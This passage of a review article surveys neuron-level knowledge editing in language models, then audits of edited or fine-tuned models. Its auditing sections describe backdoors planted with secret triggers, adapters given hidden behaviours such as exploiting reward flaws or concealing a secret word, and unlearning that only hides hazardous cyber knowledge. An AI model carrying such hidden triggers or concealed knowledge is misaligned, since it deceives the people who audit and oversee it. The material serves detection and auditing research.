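NMKE would class A as "knowledge-general" and B as "knowledge-specific", edit both, and leave C alone. It selects more neurons when the scores are spread more evenly. It then calculates an update with AlphaEdit, a layer-level method, and applies it only to the selected neurons. AlphaEdit allows only changes that leave the layer's output the same on a sample of existing knowledge.

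Liu and colleagues tested the distinction by switching off neurons in Llama 2 7B. Removing the top ten general neurons cut its accuracy on college biology questions from 37.5% to 4.2%, while removing the top 50 neurons specific to that task lowered it by only about six percentage points. But the general neurons may carry something other than knowledge. Without them, the model scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, because it produced brackets and corrupted symbols instead of answers. The separation was less clear in high school chemistry, where removing ten task-specific neurons lowered accuracy by 14 points.

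NMKE selects roughly 6,000 to 7,300 neurons to edit in each of five layers, and a layer of Llama 3 8B has 14,336.

### Rewordings and neighbouring facts

Yang, Pan and colleagues compared FiNE with layer-level editors on invented facts. These are their results for Qwen3-14B, the largest model they edited, with one fact changed at a time:

| Editor | Edited prompt | Subject under another name | Other facts about the subject | Logical consequences | Reasoning with the new fact |
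|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 22.7% | – | 17.7% | 23.2% |
| ROME | 97.2% | 70.4% | 49.3% | 20.6% | 34.4% |
| MEMIT | 98.0% | 76.6% | 47.2% | 21.1% | 35.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 97.1% | 63.2% | 55.1% | 19.8% | 30.6% |
| FiNE | 99.6% | 88.0% | 96.5% | 22.3% | 38.2% |

An unedited model should almost never give an invented answer, so its 22.8% score on the edited prompts suggests that the scoring gives credit for partial matches. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the percentages.

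FiNE's largest lead is in leaving other facts about the subject unchanged. In one example, the researchers changed the official language of the Soviet Union from Russian to Galician in Llama 2. After the ROME edit, the model also named A Coruña, a city in Galicia, as the Soviet capital, whereas it still answered Moscow after the FiNE edit. ROME ties its change to the subject's name, so the change can affect any question about the Soviet Union. FiNE instead edits neurons that contributed to the answer "Russian" on that question.

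This choice creates a different risk. To change an Indian actor's citizenship, FiNE selected neurons that promote words such as "India", "Delhi" and "Mumbai". Editing them seems more likely to disturb the model's answers about other Indian actors' citizenship than its answer about this actor's date of birth. The table doesn't measure this, because its column for other facts covers only the edited subject. CounterFact, a common set of invented facts, does include questions about similar subjects. NSE and NMKE have both been tested on these, though mostly after many edits.

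Giving the subject another name is also a mild rewording. CounterFact's rewordings change more of the sentence. On that dataset, after 100 edits, NMKE produced the new answer for 97% of edited prompts but only 56% of rewordings, compared with 99% and 80% for AlphaEdit. On ZsRE, a set of questions with paraphrases, both methods scored 95% on rewordings. Since NMKE applies AlphaEdit's own update to fewer neurons, its lower score on CounterFact rewordings seems to result from that restriction. This may be because different wordings often involve different neurons, as Chen and colleagues found.

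### What should follow from a changed birthplace

Suppose an editor makes a model say that the painter Frida Kahlo was born in Norway instead of Mexico. Several other answers should then change:

| Question | Old answer | Answer after a consistent edit |
|---|---|---|
| Where was Magdalena Carmen Frida Kahlo y Calderón born? | Mexico | Norway |
| What is the capital of the country where Kahlo was born? | Mexico City | Oslo |
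| In which country was the painter of *The Two Fridas* born? | Mexico | Norway |
| In which city was Kahlo born? | Mexico City | A Norwegian city, though the edit doesn't say which |
| Who was Kahlo's husband? | Diego Rivera | Diego Rivera |

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these consequences ripple effects. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, tests about 5,000 edits with questions of these kinds. It also checks that adding one item to a list, such as a new sibling, doesn't remove the others. Deciding what should change can be difficult because a person born in Norway, for example, could still be a Mexican citizen, so the edit leaves Kahlo's citizenship open.

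Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and a third editor on models with up to 20 billion weights. They counted only edits that had worked and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand, but average scores still ranged from 38% to 66%. Accuracy was at least 87% when questions used another name for the subject. It was much lower on questions about an edit's logical consequences, especially for popular subjects. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on these questions was 54% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. The researchers suggest that popular subjects have more connected facts to update.

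Newer editors still have this problem. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five editors on GPT-J. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have followed from an edit did, but the edits also disrupted 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit did better than ROME on the facts that should have followed (67% against 60%) but disrupted more of those that should have stayed the same (71% against 66%). Disruption was more common where the facts to preserve had similar internal representations, although this is only a correlation.

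None of those five editors works on selected neurons. FiNE does, but its results on logical consequences are no more encouraging. It scored 22.3% on Qwen3-14B, less than five points above the unedited model, and the two 95% confidence intervals overlap. The same model scored 69% when the researchers supplied the new fact in the prompt, so the questions can be answered. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge the problem for NMKE, noting that after an edit to a company's current chief executive, the model's count of how many chief executives the company has had should agree with the change.

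The failure therefore seems common to weight-editing methods in general. They train the model to give one new answer, but that training does not require the model to revise a birth city it may have stored separately. The edit may also come too late for questions that use the new fact as an intermediate step. FiNE's neurons are mostly in the higher layers, so the model may already have used "Mexico" to look up a capital before the edit takes effect. FiNE still improves reasoning scores from 23% to 38%, which suggests that the model uses the new fact in some of these questions.

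### When the model writes its own answer

Many editing studies give the model help during testing that no user could provide. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun et al., 2025) tested editors without it, on ordinary questions that the models had previously answered wrongly. Six editors scored an average of 38.5% on Llama 2 7B under these realistic conditions, compared with about 96% under the usual scoring.

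The usual scoring relies on teacher forcing, in which the test supplies the correct earlier words of the answer whatever the model would have written. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", a model that would have begun with "Albert" still gets "Wilhelm" before the test checks its second word. The test also stops the model once its answer is as long as the correct one. To see which kind of help mattered most, the researchers removed them one at a time on Llama 3 8B:

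| Conditions | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring, with teacher forcing | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| The model continues from its own words | 96.7% | 92.9% |
| A second model also judges whether the whole answer is right | 95.4% | 88.6% |
| The edited model also decides when to stop | 47.8% | 46.1% |

Most of the drop comes from letting the model decide when to stop. One edited model, when asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, gave Röntgen's name and then kept repeating it. Others gave the right answer and then added something irrelevant or contradictory. Repetition is less serious than a wrong fact, and a program could hide it by cutting off the answer. But a contradiction after the right answer is a failure of the edit. Adding ordinary task instructions to the prompt raised the final scores only to 55.6% and 52.9%.

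Editors' scores also varied widely around the 38.5% average. On Llama 2, ROME scored 58.5%, while an editor that stores corrections outside the original weights scored 1.2%. The average is still strong evidence that the usual tests exaggerate success.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, repeated this kind of test with newer models and editors. After a full sequence of ZsRE edits to Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaEdit scored 69.5% on edited facts, 55.5% on rewordings and 8.6% on implied facts. Most other weight editors fell to nearly zero.

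Models that reason at length before answering were harder to edit. On a version of Llama 8B trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, AlphaEdit succeeded on only 43% of single edits. An edit could produce the right next token and still fail because the model returned to the old fact while reasoning. Sometimes the model invented an explanation to reconcile the old fact with the new one. Like the other editors described here, FiNE trains on the answer, not the reasoning that leads to it, so it could have the same problem.

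Neither evaluation includes FiNE, NSE or NMKE. FiNE penalizes repeating the new answer, which addresses one of the faults Yang, Sun and colleagues found, but models edited with it still produce more repetitive text than unedited ones. On a measure of variety in word sequences, GPT-J scored 612 before editing, 600 after ROME and 546 after FiNE. Qwen3-14B's score fell less, from 613 to 598 after FiNE.

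The safety version of FiNE has been tested on complete responses. It finds the neurons whose activations differ most between a safe and an unsafe reply, and trains their output vectors to favour the safe one. It then applies ordinary FiNE to the reply's opening words. In Qwen3-14B, the share of safe responses to harmful requests disguised with attack prompts rose from 21.6% to 98.5%. The share was 96.4% when both the request and the attack differed from those used in the edit, compared with 81.0% for MEMIT. Replacing the selected neurons with random ones made the safety results significantly worse.

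Average performance on six general tasks hardly changed, from 58.0% before the edit to 58.5% after. The same measure of variety, here on a different scale, fell from 8.2 to 5.4, which suggests that replies became much more repetitive. The main safety scores also don't count refusals of harmless requests, so a model that became too cautious could still do well on them.

### Thousands of edits in sequence

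A model in use needs corrections continually, and each new edit starts from weights that earlier edits have already changed. According to *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026), repeated editing is harder than a single edit because small side effects accumulate and later edits can interfere with earlier ones. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites earlier studies that found noticeable degradation after only about ten edits.

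Small side effects could add up over many edits. Suppose each edit shifts an unrelated answer's lead over its nearest rival by 0.05, up or down at random. After 1,000 edits, the typical total shift is 0.05 × √1,000, or about 1.6, nearly enough to overturn a lead of 2.0. If every shift went in the same direction, the total would be 50. But if only one edit in 20 affected the neurons behind that answer, the typical shift would be 0.05 × √50, or about 0.35. This is the basic reason to restrict each edit to a few neurons.

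In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, ROME and MEMIT had success rates of 0.2% or less under realistic conditions after 1,000 edits made one at a time. In a smaller test, the researchers used MEMIT to make 100 edits in five batches and checked the earlier batches after each new one. The model lost the first corrections as later ones were added, and each new batch worked less well than the one before. Making all 1,000 MEMIT edits in one batch gave better results than spreading them out, so repeated updating causes much of the failure.

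Editing in batches doesn't always help, though. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) found that earlier editing methods did more damage when each step changed ten facts instead of one. That test changed 5,000 facts over 500 steps, so the larger total may have contributed to the damage.

Ren and colleagues propose a geometric cause. A layer's output varies a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. They compare the change that an edit makes along a direction, c, with the typical size of the model's normal signal there, s:

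R = |c| / s

A change of 0.05 is 0.5% of the normal signal if s is 10, but five times the normal signal if s is 0.01. In the worst case, where every edit pushes the same way, R grows in proportion to the number of edits. In the listed layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest direction was at least four million times as strong as the weakest.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. A large relative change in a weak direction matters only if later layers use that direction. For ROME, larger values of R went with worse scores on all four of the study's measures, but R and the scores could both have changed as edits accumulated. For AlphaEdit, R and the scores had no significant relationship. Ren and colleagues describe their theory as a hypothesis that further tests could prove wrong.

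NMKE postpones the collapse considerably in one model. Liu and colleagues edited Llama 3 8B one ZsRE fact at a time and compared NMKE with AlphaEdit, the strongest layer-level editor in their test. Each cell gives the score on edited prompts, rewordings and unrelated questions, in that order:

| Number of edits | AlphaEdit | NMKE |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99%, 98%, 97% | 93%, 90%, 95% |
| 1,000 | 93%, 84%, 58% | 95%, 85%, 77% |
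| 2,000 | 32%, 28%, 6% | 94%, 85%, 71% |
| 5,000 | 2%, 2%, 0% | 86%, 74%, 59% |

The model also kept its general ability longer with NMKE than with AlphaEdit, though it still declined. After 3,000 NMKE edits, it solved 64% of grade-school maths problems, and after 5,000 it solved 40%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, fell from 59% to 53% between those points. With AlphaEdit, the model solved none of the maths problems at either point, and its MMLU score was close to chance.

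NMKE's advantage over AlphaEdit was much smaller on other models than on Llama 3 8B. After 2,000 edits to Qwen2.5 7B, NMKE scored 96% on edited prompts and AlphaEdit scored 92%. On GPT2-XL, they scored 90% and 89%. Ren and colleagues also found that AlphaEdit's results depend heavily on its settings and on the model, so its collapse in Llama 3 8B isn't typical of layer-level editing in general. Liu and colleagues take their measures from earlier work that Yang, Sun and colleagues identify as using teacher forcing, so NMKE's scores would probably be lower if the model had to write its own answers.

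It is also unclear why NMKE lasts longer. It changes close to half of the neurons in each layer it edits, so successive edits must often affect the same ones. This doesn't fit the toy calculation, in which most edits miss a given fact's neurons. NMKE may do less damage because its total changes are smaller. After 2,000 edits, it had moved the weights in one layer less than half as far on average as AlphaEdit had.

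Another experiment suggests that leaving some neurons completely unchanged helps preserve a model's answers to unrelated questions. Liu and colleagues tried a version that scaled each neuron's update by its importance, instead of updating some neurons and leaving the rest unchanged. After 2,000 edits, it scored 19% on unrelated questions, compared with 74% for the normal version in the same test. Editing a random set of neurons of the same size would show how much of the benefit depends on choosing the right ones.

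NSE's results come from 2,000 edits in batches of 100. In Llama 3 8B, it scored 96% on CounterFact's edited prompts, 78% on rewordings and 88% on similar subjects, while MEMIT scored 66%, 65% and 52%. But CounterFact only requires the new answer to be more likely than the old one, while ZsRE requires it to be the model's first choice. On ZsRE, NSE scored 62% on edited prompts and 47% on rewordings. The unedited model already scored 37% and 36%, so the edits added only 11 points on rewordings. MEMIT scored slightly below the unedited model on both.

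Jiang and colleagues also tested general ability on six language tasks as the number of edits rose to 3,000. NSE's scores stayed close to the unedited model's throughout, while ROME's and MEMIT's collapsed somewhere between 1,000 and 2,000 edits. Their main comparison doesn't include AlphaEdit, which was a much stronger competitor in Liu and colleagues' tests.

### Failures specific to neuron-level edits

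Layer-level editors have the same trouble with implied facts, stopping and accumulated damage, so none of these problems comes from working with neurons. A neuron-level editor can also choose the wrong neurons. When Yang, Pan and colleagues tried Dai and colleagues' edit on Qwen3-14B, it failed as it had on GPT-J, and the edited model scored below the unedited one on the edited prompts. The edit left most other facts about the subject unchanged, but an edit that doesn't work can easily score well on that measure.

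Editing fewer neurons can also weaken a successful edit. Liu and colleagues tested this by editing only the neurons that NMKE had classed as both general and specific. After 2,000 edits, using this smaller set preserved unrelated answers slightly better than using the full selection (80% against 74%). But it lowered success from 94% to 75% on edited prompts and from 86% to 63% on rewordings.

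## Can an outsider tell from the weights what was changed?

An editor who records the changed neurons, their old values and the reason for the edit can easily explain and undo it. But people who download an open model usually get only its weights. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that third parties adapt such models and upload them to public hubs, and that others then build the adapted models into products. An adapted model could contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on.

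These users need to tell what was changed from the weights, without relying on the editor's record, and ideally to predict what the changed model will do on new inputs. There is good evidence that auditors can often tell what was changed when they have the original model, and patchier evidence that they can when they don't. There is much less evidence that they can predict the changed model's behavior.

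Someone with the original model can check a record of edits by applying the listed changes and seeing whether the result matches the published weights exactly. A match shows that the list is complete, but not that the changes were made for the stated purpose.

### When the auditor has the original model

Researchers call the comparison of two versions of a model "model diffing". Anthropic likens it to the "diff" tools that let programmers review the 50 lines that changed in an update without rereading a million. For a neuron-level edit, subtracting one version's weights from the other's shows exactly which weights changed and by how much.

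Some edits are easy to read from that list. Dai and colleagues' rule adds 8t′ − t to a neuron's output vector, where t′ is the new answer's vector and t is the old one's. Suppose every word's vector has length 1 and the vectors of any two different words have a dot product of 0.1. If someone had used this rule to change Frida Kahlo's birthplace from Mexico to Norway, an auditor who took the dot product of the change with each word's vector would get 7.9 for "Norway", −0.2 for "Mexico" and 0.7 for every other word, so the two answers would be at opposite ends of the list.

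Kahlo's name would not appear, because the rule doesn't change the neuron's input weights. To find out whose birthplace had changed, the auditor would have to search for text that makes the neuron fire. The subject of a ROME edit should be easier to find. In ROME's update, abᵀ, the vector b determines which subjects receive the new answer, so an auditor could run the original model on a long list of names and look for the one whose activations best match b.

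These cases are favourable because both formulas are simple. Editors such as FiNE find the added vector by optimization, so the new answer may stand out less.

### When the original is missing

*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) trained classifiers to tell whether a given fact had been edited, using the model's internal states and output probabilities. The classifiers were reliable for two models and four editing methods. But an auditor has to supply the suspect fact, and the study left open how to tell whether a model has been edited at all.

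The same researchers later removed the need for the auditor to suspect a particular fact. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the auditor has the edited model but not the original values of the edited weights, and knows nothing about the edited fact.

Their tracing method, EditScope, always gives the model the same five meaningless tokens, so only the edited weights differ between examples. During training, the researchers insert the weights from one of 600 known edits and adjust other weights in a single layer until the model outputs that edit's new answer. They then insert the weights from an edit not used in training and see what the model outputs.

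They also tried to undo edits, using a standard way of writing a matrix as a sum of simple parts in order of strength:

W′ = s₁u₁w₁ᵀ + s₂u₂w₂ᵀ + …, with s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …

Here u and w are vectors of length 1, and s is the strength of each part. An edit that pushes the model hard towards its new answer should be among the strongest parts, so the researchers delete the k strongest. Suppose the original layer has parts with strengths 5, 3 and 1, and an edit adds an independent part with strength 10. Deleting the strongest part removes exactly the edit. If the edit's strength is 2 instead, an auditor has to delete the three strongest parts to remove it, and two of those belong to the original model.

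The table shows how often each method worked on single edits. An original answer counts as restored if the first token of the model's continuation matches what it was before the edit.

| Editing method | Model | New answer identified | Original answer restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT2-XL | 99% | 95% |
| ROME | GPT-J | 98% | 80% |
| ROME | Llama 3 8B | 96% | 80% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 91% | 63% |
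| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 91% | 55% |
| MEMIT | Mistral 7B | 66% | 75% |
| AlphaEdit | GPT2-XL | 2% | 81% |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 3% | 64% |

Tracing ROME edits worked nearly as well on kinds of fact absent from the training examples, with accuracy between 87% and almost 100%. Tracing failed almost completely on AlphaEdit, and this result is more relevant to newer editors. Youssef and colleagues attribute the failure to AlphaEdit making the new answer less dominant in the weights. AlphaEdit is also designed to disturb existing knowledge less, so an edit that is better for users may be harder for an auditor to find.

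The tracing results also depend on information that an auditor may not have. The 600 training examples were edits to the same original model, so whoever made them needed its weights, and an auditor with those weights could find the change by subtracting them from the edited ones. The method makes more sense if a developer trains the decoder and gives it to auditors who can't have the original. The researchers trained the decoder separately for each editing method, and they knew which layers had changed. In the two GPT models, a ROME edit is detectable because it shifts most of a layer's output vectors in the same direction and makes them unusually similar, but Llama 3 didn't show this pattern.

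The new answer is only part of the edited fact. In the Kahlo example, the auditor would learn only "Norway". A separate classifier picked the relation, such as birthplace, from 30 possibilities and was right 65% of the time for GPT2-XL and 27% for Llama 3, compared with about 4% for guessing. Neither tool identifies the subject, which in this example is Kahlo.

Reversal counts as a success if the repaired model's first token matches the original's, a looser standard than the table may suggest. The prompt "Tim Tebow plays" counted as a success in Llama 3, although the original model continued with "for the New York Mets" and the repaired one with "for the New York Jets". In Qwen2.5, the false answer survived about a quarter of the time, and one repaired model still named Nissan as the maker of the BMW 5 Series. But reversal also moved the whole distribution of next-token probabilities much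 closer to the original model's, especially in GPT-J.

An auditor also has to decide how many parts to delete. For ROME, deleting 10 to 15 worked reasonably well in all four models. For AlphaEdit, the best number was 475 in GPT2-XL and 2,162 in Llama 3, where each edited matrix has 4,096 parts. The researchers found these numbers by checking which ones restored the original answers, which a real auditor wouldn't know. After ROME edits, repaired Llama 3 models did about as well as unrepaired ones on six language tasks, but this comparison doesn't show whether they regained the original model's performance.

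Deleting the strongest parts doesn't distinguish malicious edits from legitimate corrections. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) addresses this with a method meant to reverse chosen edits and keep the rest, and tests it on five models.

All of the edits in the table change whole layers, but *Lazare, veni foras*, by Zeng, Severi and colleagues, tested defences against hidden behaviours planted by editing fewer than ten neurons. Without access to the original models, the defences flagged 91.4% of the edited models and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the unedited ones. This is useful for deciding which models to inspect, but a flag alone is not enough to conclude that a model was edited. If one in 1,000 models on a public hub had such an edit, fewer than 1% of the flagged models would have one.

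### Finding behaviours planted by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes too many weights for anyone to read one by one. But each neuron keeps its place in the network, so an auditor can compare it with its counterpart in the original model, as Shone and Dunlap did. They found that fine-tuning tends to reuse neurons whose functions the model learned in its original training. This makes the comparison interpretable, because a description of a neuron in the original model is still informative about its role after fine-tuning.

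They applied the method to models that researchers had deliberately given particular faults. These faults were backdoors; emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly more widely; and subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output.

The main auditing test used 68 adapters, small sets of added weights that modify a model, according to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report on the research. Of the 68, 58 had a hidden behaviour and 10 were clean. The behaviours included believing planted false facts, exploiting flaws in a reward, and assuming the user's gender. Some models hinted at a secret word but would never say it or confirm a correct guess.

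Claude Opus 5.5 audited the 58 models without knowing how each had been trained. It examined each model three times with each of three sets of tools. With only the models' outputs, it identified the behaviour in 40% of audits. When it could also steer a model along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most, it succeeded in 61%. Adding the neuron readings raised this to 75%.

The neurons' contribution is most fairly measured by the rise from 61% to 75%, or about 24 more correct audits out of 174. This is a substantial gain, because the 61% method already used the difference between the two models. One adapter made a model bring up Israeli food only when the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs, yet the auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times.

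A quarter of the audits still failed. The percentages cover only models with something to find, so they don't show how often the auditor would report false positives. Claude Opus 5.5 also graded the audits, so the grader might share some of the auditor's mistakes. This is less of a problem because the grader had descriptions of each model's training.

A bigger doubt is whether deliberately planted behaviours are too easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) showed that training on a narrow topic leaves signs an auditor can read by comparing the model's activations with those of the base model. *Diff Mining* (2026) cites an argument by Julian Minder and co-authors that these signs make narrowly fine-tuned models unrealistic tests of auditing. A commercial model goes through much broader training, and a harmful change could be among many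 harmless ones.

Auditing competitions have given mixed results. *Diff Mining* describes one in which teams looked for 52 hidden biases and some failed after tens of hours. In another case, the auditing team correctly classified only one of five models. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* makes its tests harder by running every method on the unmodified base model, where there is nothing to find, and on backdoors designed to evade particular methods.

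Shone and Dunlap's results support using neurons to interpret a change, but they don't show that edits should be small. The fine-tuning that produced these models wasn't confined to a few neurons, yet the auditor could often interpret it. Auditors may therefore get some of the transparency that supporters expect from neuron-level editing even when no one has made such an edit.

### Knowledge that only seems to be gone

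An editor's honest record of a change can still mislead if the editor misunderstands what the change did. Unlearning is training meant to make a model lose dangerous knowledge. Developers often judge it by the model's score on questions about that knowledge, but a low score could mean either that the knowledge is gone or that something stops the model from using it.

Shone and Dunlap examined 23 publicly available models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. The test was WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions. 新智元 reports that some models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing when they had to choose a letter. Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the answers. Fourteen of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.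 A model that had lost the knowledge should rank the right answer first much less often.

Comparing neurons before and after the training helps explain the gap. In many of these models, the calculation that recalls a fact still favoured the right answer, which it should not do if unlearning had removed the fact. The training had added something that interfered with the calculation. Sometimes text about the forbidden topic triggered this interference, much like a backdoor. In other models, the right answer emerged partway through the layers and later neurons suppressed it. Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

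A model that can rank the right answer above three wrong ones may still be unable to explain the subject or apply it. The other nine models may also have kept the knowledge, since they failed only this one test. A separate paper, *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), supports this concern. It describes a controlled study at Microsoft Research in which standard tests suggested that a model had forgotten something, but changed questions and strategic prompts suggested otherwise.

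Hiding an answer still has some value because it stops casual users from getting it. But an outside auditor needs to know whether the answer was hidden or removed, and the neuron comparison is better evidence of this than the test score developers usually rely on.

### From reading a change to forecasting behaviour

An auditor who identifies a hidden behaviour has made a general prediction about what the model will do. In the Israeli food case, the auditor described a behaviour that appeared in none of the available outputs. But the grader compared the auditor's account with a description of the training. A stricter test would have the auditor predict the model's replies to new prompts, then compare those predictions with the actual replies.

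The difference matters because an auditor who knows what a change is about often can't predict its results. In their work on how models recall facts, Shone and Dunlap switched off neurons that helped a model name Gabriel García Márquez as the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. According to 新智元, the model then named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American writer. An auditor who read descriptions of those neurons might well have expected the model to get the author wrong, and perhaps to name another writer from the region, but would have had little basis for predicting Borges. The list of neurons could also be long, since making the model get a fact wrong required changing between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested.

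Tigges and colleagues' 95% accuracy doesn't settle the question either, because it measures whether a description predicts when a neuron will fire, not what the model will then write. Researchers could test this directly by giving auditors a list of changed neurons and their descriptions, then asking them to predict which answers to a fixed set of prompts will change and how. A second group would make the same predictions using only the original model's answers. The difference between the two groups' scores would show how much the list helps. The prompts should include some that seem unrelated to the edit, because an undisclosed side effect would be hardest to foresee there.

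## Do other kinds of edit work better than editing neurons?

Every transformer already has neurons, so researchers can edit them without building anything first. Researchers have proposed other units that may be easier to describe or cause fewer side effects when edited, but using them requires training a second model to find them or designing the original model differently. Fine-tuning doesn't require finding units.

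No other kind of edit is at once easier to describe, less prone to side effects and less resource-intensive than editing neurons. Fine-tuning every layer has worked best for behaviour that must depend on context. Editing units that are easier to interpret than neurons looks promising, but the evidence comes from small models or from comparisons with crude neuron edits.

### Features learned by a second model

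A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to copy a model's activations by way of a longer list of units, which researchers call features. From a list of activations, h, it computes the features, f, and then the copy, ĥ:

f = σ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

Here σ keeps values above a learned threshold and turns the rest into zero. Each feature has its own column in W₂, a fixed direction that works much like a neuron's output vector. Training adjusts the matrices and the constants b₁ and b₂ to make this total as small as possible:

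|h − ĥ|² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term penalizes errors in the copy, and the second penalizes using many features at once.

The earlier pentagon example, in which two neurons represent five concepts, shows what an SAE can recover and can miss. Suppose an SAE has one feature for each corner of the pentagon and a threshold of 0.5.

| What is present | Neurons' activations | Active feature | SAE's copy |
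|---|---|---|---|
| "Apple" at full strength | (1, 0) | "Apple", at 1 | (1, 0) |
| "Apple" at 0.4 | (0.4, 0) | None | (0, 0) |
| "Dog" and "heart" together | (0.62, 0) | "Apple", at 0.62 | (0.62, 0) |

In the first row, the SAE separates a concept that no single neuron represents alone. In the second, it loses a weak signal. Keeping the feature active would add a penalty of λ, while dropping it adds only 0.4² = 0.16 to the error, so training favours dropping it whenever λ is above 0.16. In the third row, the reconstruction is perfect, but the feature is wrong.

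The lost signals add up in real models. Bushnaq pointed out that running a model on the copies does more harm than the small rise in loss suggests. An editor who works through features can't see or change whatever the copies leave out.

In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen and colleagues compared features with knowledge neurons in two Gemma 2 models. To test how well each feature or neuron could be described, they showed GPT-4o-mini the three facts that most activated that feature or neuron and asked it to predict the activation on six others. The correlation between predicted and real activations was about 0.6 for the best kind of feature and between 0.13 and 0.18 for neurons. Features were also more specific, staying mostly inactive when the input contained no facts from the relations they corresponded to, while the neurons for those relations were still active.

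The gap in description may be partly due to the test, because three examples and a small model are a weak way to describe a neuron. Tigges and colleagues got much better descriptions in 2026 from agents that ran experiments. The larger effect of features on the model's answers, reported earlier, is also uncertain. To switch off a feature, Chen and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the SAE's copy minus that feature, so the measured drop includes any damage from the copy itself. Subtracting only the feature's contribution from the original activations would avoid this.

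### Erasing private details

Chen and colleagues then used features to make a lasting edit, with a method called FeatureErase. They invented 1,500 phone numbers, home addresses and email addresses, trained the models on them, and then tried to erase them. For each feature linked to a private detail, FeatureErase finds the neurons that contribute most to the feature's direction and sets selected weights in the MLP's output matrix to zero. The neuron-based method instead sets the whole output vector of each chosen neuron to zero.

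| Model | Method | Detail withheld, original question | Detail withheld, rewordings | Unrelated questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | FeatureErase | 81% | 77% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Neurons | 62% | 25% | 19% |
| Gemma 2 9B | FeatureErase | 70% | 67% | 65% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Neurons | 58% | 20% | 20% |

FeatureErase did better on every measure and raised perplexity only about a third as much. The most useful difference is on reworded questions, since a detail isn't private if rephrasing the question brings it back. But a score of 60% to 65% on unrelated questions still suggests considerable damage, if the models could answer most of them before the edit.

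The comparison is weaker evidence about neurons in general than it seems. FeatureErase also changes neurons' output vectors, using the features to decide which numbers in them to remove. It was compared with the crudest kind of neuron edit, and an optimized editor such as FiNE would have been harder to beat. FeatureErase can't replace one fact with another, and Chen and colleagues consider their way of translating features back into weights suboptimal.

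Training the SAEs is the larger obstacle. An SAE of the size Chen and colleagues describe, with 36,864 features for 9,216 neurons, needs about 680 million weights for its two matrices. One SAE for each of the smaller Gemma's 26 layers would bring the total to nearly 18 billion weights, several times as many as the model itself has. Chen and colleagues could avoid this training because Google had already published SAEs for every layer of these models, but for most models an editor would have to train them.

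### Features against simpler methods

Even with a trained SAE, an editor may get better results from simpler methods such as prompting and fine-tuning, as the AxBench results showed. A test in *Human Interventions as Labels* suggests that one reason is that the features that best reveal a behaviour may not be the ones that control it.

The behaviour was asking an unnecessary question. Told to "ship the draft addressed to Sam" when there is only one such draft, an AI agent would ask which draft the user meant. The researchers trained a probe to predict from the activations of Gemma 2 2B whether the model was about to ask. Ten SAE features predicted this as well as the probe did. The researchers then shifted the activations to the level typical of cases where the model simply acted, and counted how often it stopped asking:

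| What they changed | Cases in which the model stopped asking |
|---|---|
| The ten most predictive features | 7 of 78 |
| Features specific to the behaviour | 0 of 78 |
| The probe's direction | 9 of 76 |
| The direction between "always ask" and "never ask" instructions | 76 of 76 |

The last direction, the difference between the model's average activations under two instructions, took the least work to find and worked every time. Some of the features that had no effect had descriptions about choice and unclarity, so an editor who chose by description would probably have picked them. The features came from one SAE at one layer and were tested at only one strength. A stronger push along the probe's direction stopped 83% of the questions, but the researchers didn't try the features at that strength.

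Other learned replacements can mislead by leaving out intermediate steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a tool that imitates a model's computation with features spanning several layers. In a toy network whose workings the researchers knew, the tool could turn a chain of several steps into a sum of one-step shortcuts with the same output. Someone using the tool to plan an edit would not find the intermediate step they wanted to change.

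### Training a model with few connections

Developers can also train a model to be less tangled from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI forced most weights to be zero by keeping only the largest ones in each matrix after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream.

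They trained these models on Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform the task while everything outside the circuit was held at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

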